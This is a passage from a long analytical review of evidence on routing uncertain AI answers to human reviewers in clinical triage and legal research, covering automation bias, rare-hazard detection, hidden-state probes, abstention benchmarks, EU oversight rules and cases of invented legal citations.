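Deferral removed nearly all the extra overtreatment that the wrong predictions caused, but none of the undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the diagnoses still on display may have drawn their attention away from the withheld one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, but this comparison was exploratory.

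If a nurse's miss rate rose by the same amount, from 31% to 42%, she would miss about five more of the 49 flagged hazards in the worked example. A clinic that withholds a whole answer is closer to the Serengeti study than to the study by Jabbour and colleagues, which withheld one prediction while showing others. But the Serengeti participants were not clinicians, and their overall accuracy doesn't show how many animals they missed. The clinic should count its nurses' missed hazards separately from their false alarms.

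### Looking for rare hazards

People tend to miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. That prevalence is close to the worked example's, where 11% of flags are real, and the miss rate would correspond to the rows of the first table in which the nurse catches half. Trained nurses should do better than students, although researchers have also found the effect in mammography screening.

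If each reviewer misses more than half of the hazards, a majority vote among several reviewers will usually miss them too. In this experiment, the miss rate rose with the number of votes. Treating a message as urgent when either of two nurses thinks it is would catch more hazards but also cause more false alarms.

Feedback seems to help reviewers. On a platform where people label medical images, Epping and colleagues mixed in test images with known answers and told the labellers how they had done. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the real images throughout, but labellers missed fewer of them when half of the test images showed cancerous cells than when only 20% did. They also did better when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. A clinic could similarly add old messages with known outcomes to the nurse's queue, half of them hazards, and give her the result after each one.

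In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies that a model had deferred. When one type of galaxy dominated, participants became less accurate on the common type, not the rare one. The researchers suspect that a long run of the same answer made people doubt it, as happens to students in multiple-choice exams. In triage, this error would produce false alarms, which do much less harm than missed hazards. Expectations may explain why the result differs from that of the blood-cell experiment, where students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in advance.

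Experts can also review many false flags without obvious harm. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and an AI system marked 2,264 examinations as suspicious, of which 115 (5.1%) proved to be cancer. A consensus meeting reduced recalls to 838 patients, including all 115 with cancer. The 115 may not include cancers that the meeting wrongly dismissed.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

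Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the largest effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

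Other studies found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of a tissue sample. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. Time pressure didn't make abandoning a correct judgement more common, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers considered normal from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

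People can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading when it came from an AI instead of a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

Reviewers are more likely to accept wrong advice when evidence appears to support it. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to answer first, then showed them the model's answer with citations and let them revise. When the physician was right and the model wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. Perceived support also helped when the model was right and the physician wrong, raising the share who adopted the model's answer from 34% to 77%. The researchers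 did not assign support at random, so some of the difference may reflect how convincing the wrong answers were.

Alert fatigue develops over time, as frequent false alarms lead people to stop taking alarms seriously. Most of these experiments are too short to measure it. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study finished in about 20 minutes, and Pesenti and colleagues limited the number of images to avoid fatigue. A nurse who faces 418 false flags for every 49 real ones for months might do considerably worse than the participants in these experiments.

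Even a visible failure may not keep people alert for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible sign. Immediately after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11, though these numbers are small. Participants were also often confident after missing a defect, so a nurse's confidence would be a poor measure of her accuracy.

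### Messages without a flag

In the worked example, six hazards remain among about 7,940 unflagged "routine" answers. If nurses still glance at these messages, they may take the missing flag as reassurance and overlook a hazard. If nobody reads them, the clinic misses whatever a nurse would have caught. In the mammography data, that loss would be the 141 cancers radiologists had found but the AI ruled out, partly offset by other cancers the AI might help radiologists find.

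A random check of these messages mainly tests the probe. In a sample of 500, a clinic should expect 0.3 or 0.4 hazards if the probe performs as assumed, and about three if it has become useless. Nurses may overlook hazards this rare, so the clinic should add some known hazards to the sample to measure how many the nurses catch.

### What the reviewer should see

None of these experiments showed reviewers a probe's reading next to a conflicting answer, so the best display for a flagged message is partly a matter of judgement. The clearest evidence is against showing the model's answer. The model called every hazard among the flagged messages "routine", so showing its answer would mislead the nurse about every hazard. In the Serengeti study, showing a wrong prediction without a deferral note lowered accuracy by 8.7 points.

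If the clinic flags only "routine" answers, the nurse can infer the model's answer even when it is hidden. Mixing the flagged messages with the 1,589 that the model called urgent would prevent this, but hazards would then make up only about 5% of her queue, which could make them easier to miss.

The probe's reading makes the nurse more likely to choose "emergency". This helps with the 49 hazards, and for the 418 harmless messages the usual harm is an unnecessary appointment. But if she sees the reading first, she may accept it without forming her own view. Asking people to decide before they see a recommendation is one way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*.

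Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested a similar sequence in a pilot study. Their system read reports of spinal MRI scans and averaged two probabilities, one that the model stated in its text and one from a classifier on its hidden states. The system deferred the 30 predictions about which the hidden-state classifier was least certain. Twenty biomedical researchers first judged these cases themselves, and saw the model's probability and its reasons for and against a diagnosis only if they disagreed with the model. All 20 became more accurate with this guidance, and on average they were more accurate than the model. But participants who agreed with the model went straight to the next case, so the procedure could not correct an error that both had made.

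A clinic could adapt this by showing the nurse the flagged message without the model's answer and recording her first judgement. If she wrote "routine", she would then see the probe's reading, such as 90%, and how often similar flags have been right. The clinic should test the display by counting the hazards nurses miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

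### Oversight duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used for emergency triage of patients. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", a phrase that Basu and colleagues quote. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

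These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses the Act lists, including emergency triage, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The EU AI Act doesn't require a probe or set a maximum error rate for reviewers. A nurse who can override every answer but misses half of the hazards in flagged cases has the power to intervene that Article 14 requires, but her oversight is hardly effective.

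## Evidence from clinical use

None of the clinical systems described below uses disagreement between a model's hidden states and its answer to route real patients' cases, though a hospital could be doing this without having published it. The studies that examined hidden states used stored records or constructed questions. The systems used with patients routed cases by visible scores or without any score.

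The closest design is the spinal MRI system of Strong and colleagues, which produces the two estimates that a disagreement flag would compare, but averages them. If the text gives a disorder a probability of 95% and the classifier gives it 5%, the average is 50%, the same as when both give 50%. The pilot selected cases for review by the classifier's uncertainty alone, so cases where the classifier confidently contradicted the text would have been among the last to reach a reviewer.

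### Retinal questions with missing or conflicting findings

*From Retinal Evidence to Safe Decisions* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) introduces RETINA-SAFE, a benchmark built from records of diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. It has 12,522 multiple-choice questions, each with a short text describing what a retinal image showed. In 1,149 questions, the findings support an answer. In 5,107, they contradict a misleading cue in the question. In the other 6,266, they are insufficient, so the model should defer.

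Their detector, Evidence-Conditioned Risk Triage (ECRT), works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The software runs the question and that answer through the model twice, once with the findings and once without them.
3. It measures how much the hidden states and the output scores differ between the two runs. A classifier made of decision trees turns the differences into a probability that the case is unsafe, meaning that the findings are conflicting or insufficient.
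4. For unsafe cases, a second classifier decides which of the two problems is present.

The team set the threshold to catch 95% of unsafe cases in a validation set. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 0.84 with Llama 3-8B to 0.97 with Qwen2.5-7B. The best competing trained detector scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower, and the best method based on uncertainty or consistency scored 0.15 to 0.19 lower. P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct, performed at chance on Llama 3-8B (0.51).

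At this threshold ECRT flagged 86–87% of all cases, mainly because nine in ten questions are unsafe by design. In a clinic where only 50 of every 1,000 questions had conflicting or insufficient findings, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 48 correct flags with either model, plus 256 false flags with Llama and 20 with Qwen.

The definition of "unsafe" is a bigger problem. Yu and colleagues label cases by how the question relates to the findings, so a case can be unsafe even when the model answers it correctly. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right option for 59% of the supported questions, 88% of the conflicting ones and 21% of the insufficient ones. At those rates, even a perfect detector of the labels would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, since 49% of the flagged answers would be wrong, against 41% of the released ones. ECRT resembles the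 probe for corrupted arithmetic more than a detector of wrong answers. It may help a clinic find records that lack information, but its balanced accuracy doesn't measure how many wrong answers it would stop.

The wording of the questions may also reveal the labels. The questions are rule-generated and average 34 words when the findings support an answer and 47 when they contradict a cue. The comparison does not include a classifier given only the question. The team kept questions with the same findings together when splitting the data, but did not keep patients separate across the splits.

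### Unsupported facts in discharge summaries

In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) looked for errors in discharge summaries, which tell patients what happened during a hospital stay. They used 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by a language model, all based on records from one Boston hospital. Two medical experts had marked the passages that the hospital record did not support. These passages made up 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1% in the generated ones.

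The method also runs the finished summary through a model twice, once with the hospital record and once without it. For each token it collects up to 454 features in the smaller models, including the size of the hidden states, the attention to the record and the change in the output scores. A classifier trained on the experts' marks then estimates how likely each token is to be unsupported.

Unsupported tokens are rare, so the team relied on the area under the precision-recall curve. This is the average, across all levels of sensitivity, of the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported. A random classifier scores about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the generated ones.

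| Author of the summaries | Model that read them | Reverse probing | Best of eight alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Doctors | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Language model | Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Language model | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The classifier's lead over the alternatives was large on the doctors' summaries but almost disappeared on the generated ones with the 70B model. Some of the lead may come from the experts' labels, since none of the alternatives trained a classifier on them. The team held out a fifth of the summaries for testing. Twenty summaries would contain about 57 unsupported passages if doctors wrote them and 23 if a model generated them, which is too few for precise estimates.

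AUROC would have been misleading here. With OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, it was higher on the generated summaries than on the doctors' (0.94 against 0.88), but the area under the precision-recall curve was much lower (0.29 against 0.50).

Part of the benefit may not require access to hidden states. The most consistent predictor was how much the model's overall output scores changed when the software removed the record, and a provider could return those scores without exposing the model's inner layers. Simpler linear classifiers relied more on the hidden states but performed worse.

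The models that processed the summaries had not generated them, so the study did not test whether a model's hidden states contradict its own answer. The method is closer to having a second reader check someone else's note. The two passes took under 20 minutes for 100 summaries, whereas methods that sample repeatedly took seven to eight hours. Marking individual words would also show a reviewer where to look, unlike a single score for a case, but no clinician used the marks in the study.

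### Confidence on medical exam questions

Researchers have tested output-level signals more broadly. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The median rating was at least 90 for every model, and the ratings separated right from wrong answers poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.70. The probability of the chosen answer letter separated them better for all nine models, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.87.

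Based on the published rates for GPT-4o, releasing only the answers above the best threshold would have kept 72% of them, and about 2% of those would have been wrong. A third of the withheld answers would have been wrong, so they would have been worth reviewing. The team chose the threshold using the same questions, which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

Token probability is a hard baseline for a medical probe to beat. Its AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.73, while Liu's correctness probe reached 0.610 on medical questions with the same model. The comparison is rough because Liu's model reasoned at length before answering. Token probability did worse in another language, with its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B falling to 0.59 on questions from the Chinese licensing exam.

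Results vary by specialty too. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared several output-level signals across ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy computed from ten answers worked best overall, but its reliability depended on the specialty and the type of question. Accuracy also varied. DeepSeek-R1-70B got 83–93% of questions right in ten specialties but 31% in speech-language pathology, where guessing would get 25%. A single abstention threshold for a whole hospital could work in cardiology but fail in speech-language pathology.

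### Whether models decline when they should

Unlike ordinary exam questions, patients' questions often have no right answer among the available options. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to delete a key detail from exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human annotators checked a sample and judged abstaining appropriate for 78% of the altered questions in it.

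The annotators agreed with 71% of the model's abstentions, but the model abstained on only 13% of the questions where they thought it should. These percentages fit a sample of 49 questions in which the model abstained seven times, five of them correctly, and answered 33 questions it should have declined. The sample is small, but the model missed too many abstentions for chance to explain.

Adding the option to abstain raised the models' measured uncertainty more than deleting the key detail did. The measure therefore depended heavily on how the question was presented, and less on whether the facts needed to answer it were present.

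Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *CLEAR* how much the wording of an abstention option affects whether models choose it. They replaced the right answer in multiple-choice questions with an abstention option, so every other choice was wrong. On difficult cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. "I need assistance" is the closest of the three to escalation, and on average the 17 models chose it least. In several model families, the gap between the ability to find a right answer and the ability to reject wrong ones grew with model size.

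The wording of the abstention option affects any flag that compares a probe with the model's decision to answer. Changing the option from "none of the above" to "I need assistance" could sharply increase the number of disagreements, even with the same cases and probe.

### Escalation in simulated clinical work

In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models escalate at the right moment. One author wrote 40 scenarios, such as a prescription refill request or a call to a nurse line, and the team turned them into 400 short episodes. Each scenario appeared with complete information and in versions with missing, outdated, conflicting or late information. The model had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. Of the 320 test episodes, 100 required escalation.

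The team tried a neutral prompt, then one instructing the model to look for risks and treat missed escalations as worse than unnecessary ones. Finally, they added rules that searched the episode for phrases suggesting danger, conflict or missing facts, and combined the matches with the model's stated confidence.

| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Missed, risk prompt | Missed, with rules | Needless escalations, with rules |
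|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% | 97% | 16% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 90% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 46% | 16% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 48% | 12% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 32% | 24% | 7% |

Gemma did worse with the risk prompt because it asked for clarification in cases it had previously escalated. A policy based only on stated confidence brought no gain on any model, and the phrase rules did as well or better without stated confidence.

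The rules were fragile, however. When the team reworded 30 of the phrases, for example from "shortness of breath" to "dyspnea", the rules went from catching all of them to none. One rule also found "arm" and "numb" inside "pharmacy, lot number" and raised a false alarm. Matching the phrases by meaning, with vectors from a small language model, recovered 90% of the reworded danger signs but only 30% of the phrases about missing facts. This gives some reason to hope a probe on hidden states would handle new wording better than a word list does, but the study didn't test one. No clinician checked the author's labels.

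Some failures looked like a gap between knowledge and action. A patient who had asked for a refill of thyroid medication later reported palpitations, tremor and weight loss. Gemma labeled these as signs of too much thyroid hormone but returned a request for clarification instead of escalating.

### When the reasoning names the right step

The oncology study *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* found a gap between the model's reasoning and its decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of its 2,005 treatment decisions, depending on the model. The team ran all nine models through an online service that returned text, and scored them with a program that read only that text. Because the reasoning and the decision are both output, a gap between them doesn't show that the hidden states contradicted the answer.

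A model can also mention a step without favouring it. Often the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed them all before asking for more information. Cautious models such as Qwen 3.6-Plus had the largest gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, mainly because it committed to a decision more readily. It acted without enough information on 21% of the guideline items, compared with 4–8% for the cautious models.

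A clinic couldn't use the published measure as a flag, because the program was given the right step in advance. Without it, the software would have to flag every answer whose reasoning mentions a step that the decision leaves out, including many right answers. Even a version with no false alarms would have caught only about 13% of the items that Qwen 3.6-Plus did not get fully right, because for most of them the right step wasn't in the text.

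### Routing scans to radiologists

Medical imaging has the longest record of routing cases by score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described one such system, CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). CoDoC uses an image classifier's confidence score, an output-level signal. It learns from past cases the range of scores in which doctors are more reliable than the classifier, then sends scans in that range to a doctor and leaves the rest to the classifier.

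On past mammograms from the UK, the system would have cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the doctors' workload by 66%, compared with the usual reading by two radiologists. The team replayed decisions that doctors had already made and routed no actual patients, so the results leave out any effect that a deferral has on the doctor's judgement.

The MASAI trial in Sweden used an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists would read a mammogram. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with an AI system that scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, who could see the score. The reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary screening group.

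Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, including those the radiologists had missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

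A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports using a score to decide how much review a case receives, but provides little evidence about releasing cases with no review. Its follow-up tracked women whose scans had seemed normal, and is a good example for a clinic that wants to count the hazards among released answers.

The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to a disagreement flag, an alert that appeared when a radiologist had called a scan normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. Among about 261,000 women screened with the system, the alert appeared 3,959 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 19 led to a diagnosis, a yield that was low but still worthwhile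 because the radiologist had been about to dismiss those scans.

The yield may not carry over to a probe. The radiologist and the AI formed their judgements separately, so one could catch the other's mistakes. A probe uses the same hidden states that produced the model's answer, so it is more likely to share the model's mistakes.

### Alerts to clinicians in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied language-model alerts during ordinary consultations. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes as they worked. The model graded each decision green, yellow or red. Clinicians had to open a red alert but could overrule it.

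The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who later rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The ratings relied on written notes, which the tool prompted clinicians to complete, so better documentation may explain some of the improvement.

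The software also ran silently for the comparison group, so the team could count how many of that group's visits ended with a red grade. The share was about 40%, compared with 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts. The difference emerged only after Penda began coaching staff and tracking how they responded. Any flag probably needs similar support, whatever signal triggers it. The error reductions don't carry over, because the tool checked the decisions of clinicians who already knew the patient, while a nurse who opens a flagged message has to start from the message itself.

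### Readings from patients at home

In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel, an AI agent that sorts blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients with chronic diseases. The researchers work for AnsibleHealth, which runs such a monitoring service. For each reading, the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, searched the patient's records and chose one of four levels: emergency, urgent, monitor or not an issue. The routing depended only on the level it wrote.

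The team ran it on 500 past readings from 340 patients. Three clinicians from a panel of six graded each reading without seeing the agent's answer, and their majority vote served as the standard. For the 467 readings with a majority, the results were:

| Measure | Agent | Fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency readings caught | 92 of 104 | 102 of 104 |
| Other readings wrongly escalated | 52 of 363 | 148 of 363 |
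| Share of escalations that were right | 64% | 41% |

The agent caught 23 of the 24 emergencies. It missed ten more urgent or emergency readings than the fixed thresholds did, but raised about a third as many false alarms. The reduction in false alarms may be worth the additional misses for a service whose staff ignore most alerts.

The standard itself was unreliable, since two clinicians gave the same reading the same level only 60% of the time, and their median time per reading was between 7 and 28 seconds. Kim and colleagues also report that the agent caught 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60% for individual clinicians. That comparison is less certain than it looks because it pools 40 judgements on at most 24 different readings.

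Two physicians then reviewed the 17 readings that the agent had placed at least two levels above the majority. After discussion, they considered none of the escalations unwarranted, but they had seen the agent's reasoning, which could have swayed them. The team did not arrange a similar review of the 12 urgent or emergency readings that the agent had missed. Nobody acted on the agent's answers during the study, so the study has no results on patient outcomes.

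A clinic could use disagreement between repeated runs to choose which readings to send to a person. When the study's team ran the agent five times on each of 100 readings, the agent chose the same level every time for 83 of them, which would leave 17 for human review. The five runs cost about $1.70 per reading. The team did not check whether the agent was wrong more often on those 17. They could not use a probe to read the model's internal state, because that isn't possible with a closed model such as Claude.

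### Staged review in Utah

In a Utah pilot, physician review depends on how many patients the AI system has treated, not on any measure of confidence. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in October 2026, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the system, from Nolla Health, may prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. A doubtful case late in the pilot therefore gets no more attention than an easy one. The report gave no results for patients because the pilot had just begun.

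If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to 0.6%. These early stages could also supply the data that a disagreement flag needs. A developer who saved the model's hidden states during the reviews would have 500 labelled cases from the right population, and could test whether a probe would have picked out the prescriptions that physicians changed. If the error rate is low, though, those cases might include only a handful of changes, too few to train a probe and barely enough to test one.

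## Evidence from legal use

A lawyer can often check a model's answer against a published source before relying on it, whereas a nurse sorting messages has no such source for a new patient. In law, a disagreement flag is therefore most useful for errors that this check would miss. A model may invent a case, cite a real case for something the court never said, or offer the closest match when no case supports the argument. Other errors don't involve citations. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 kinds of error that AI agents make in legal work, only one of which is inventing a source. Others include overlooking an exception to a rule and getting a deadline wrong.

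### Sanctions and error rates

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) tracks decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 19 October it listed 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). Of the 2,203 cases, 933 (42%) involved someone citing a real authority for a claim it did not support. The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without such errors.

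Some penalties have been much larger than the one in *Mata*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings.

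Many legal research tools search a database first and give the model the documents they find, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Demir cites a 2025 paper by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial tools of this kind hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the test queries. These rates may not apply to current products.

More recently, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems built by researchers and counted answers with at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or did not support. The best system, which used GPT-5, made such a claim in 8% of its answers about Luxembourg's civil law and 20% of those about the EU's data protection law. The worst systems, which used Llama-3.1-8B, did so in nearly half. The exact rates may be unreliable because, for several systems, the paper reports more answers with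 a contradicted claim than answers with any faulty claim, which is impossible if both figures use the same labels.

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. Only 1.5% of the GPT-5 system's claims about data protection law were faulty, but its answers averaged 18 claims each. If the whole answer were flagged, the lawyer would still have to find the faulty claim.

Newer models don't always invent fewer cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.2% with the best 2024 version of GPT-4o, and 6.6% with GPT-5.1 from late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the 1.2% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.6% rate.

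### Citations from memory

Models do much worse when they have to recall specific authorities without searching. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models using about 24,000 questions built from 1,000 US court opinions. In one task, the model read a legal question based on an opinion and had to list the authorities the court had cited. The score, from 0 to 100, combined the share of the model's citations that matched the court's with the share of the court's citations the model listed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 6.8. When the model received part of the list and had to complete it, the best score was 6.4.

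A real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court hadn't cited it, so these low scores don't show how many citations were invented. Among low-scoring answers, 89% from GPT-5-mini and more than 94% from every other model named a specific authority instead of abstaining. The prompt encouraged this by telling the models to list citations directly.

Chen and colleagues then told three open models not to guess if they were uncertain about a citation. The table shows how often a low-scoring answer still named an authority:

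| Model | Ordinary prompt | With instruction to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 62.7% |

The instruction didn't make the citations more accurate, and scores stayed near zero. Since the models almost never recovered the right authorities, they should have abstained nearly every time, but even Llama did so in only 37% of its low-scoring answers.

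### Choosing an authority or declining

Demir used 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US court opinions, to test whether models decline when the right authority is missing. In each passage, a court cites an earlier case and summarises its holding, meaning what the earlier court decided. The dataset removes the summary, and the model has to pick it from five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings is right, and made it the correct answer in 1,670 passages by replacing the true holding with a similar one from another case.

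Six of the ten models were ordinary generative models that returned the letter of one option. The other four were decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These probabilities are an output-level signal. By default, a decision model declines when "none" is its most probable option, but a user can set a different threshold.

| Model | Accuracy on the original task | Chose a holding when none was right | Declined when a holding was right |
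|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev (TypeSafe) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| *Generative models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
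| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev chose a wrong holding least often when none was right, but it also declined a quarter of the answerable passages. Gemini balanced these two errors better. With its threshold set to decline as many answerable passages as Gemini did, pplx-decider recognised that the right holding was missing in 58% of such cases, compared with Gemini's 62%, but cost about one fifty-fifth as much to run.

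Disagreement between the two models was useful for flagging wrong citations. On 3,720 passages, Gemini alone cited a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. Accepting its answer only when pplx-decider agreed cut this to 9.4% but raised needless reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. Each wrong citation avoided therefore required about one extra needless review, which is worthwhile for a lawyer who could face sanctions. The full workload is larger because Demir's count of needless reviews excludes passages whose true holding was missing. With those included, a lawyer would have to research at least a third of all passages.

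A law firm can also train a model that runs on its own computers. After Qwen3-8B was trained on 10,000 labelled examples, its probability for "none" separated passages that had a right holding from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.889, up from 0.658. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.023. Demir didn't compare these probabilities with a probe, though this was possible because Qwen is an open model.

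Real legal research is harder than this test in some ways, because a case may have been overruled or come from the wrong jurisdiction. Replacing one holding with another doesn't reproduce those problems.

### Probes on court decisions

Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, compared withholding suspect answers with reversing them. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted the outcomes of appeals to India's Supreme Court, which the paper describes as bail cases. For each model, the team trained a correctness probe, in this case a small neural network, on activity inside the model's layers at the first token of its answer. With only two possible outcomes, the software could either withhold a suspect answer or switch it to the other one. The published percentages imply these results on 1,517 appeals, for a probe that used the last three layers:

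| Model | Accuracy alone | Answers withheld | Wrong among withheld | Wrong among released | Accuracy if reversed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 57% | 68% | 15% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 45% | 63% | 23% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 28% | 80% | 26% | 76% |

Reversing Llama's 858 suspect answers would correct about 583 and make the other 275 wrong. A reviewer who got all 858 right would avoid those 275 new errors, or about one for every three reviews. Qwen's flags were more accurate, so avoiding one error would take about five reviews. This matches the earlier rule for choosing between repair and referral, in which a more reliable flag favors repair. But about a quarter of the answers were still wrong after reversal, which is far too many for decisions about people's liberty.

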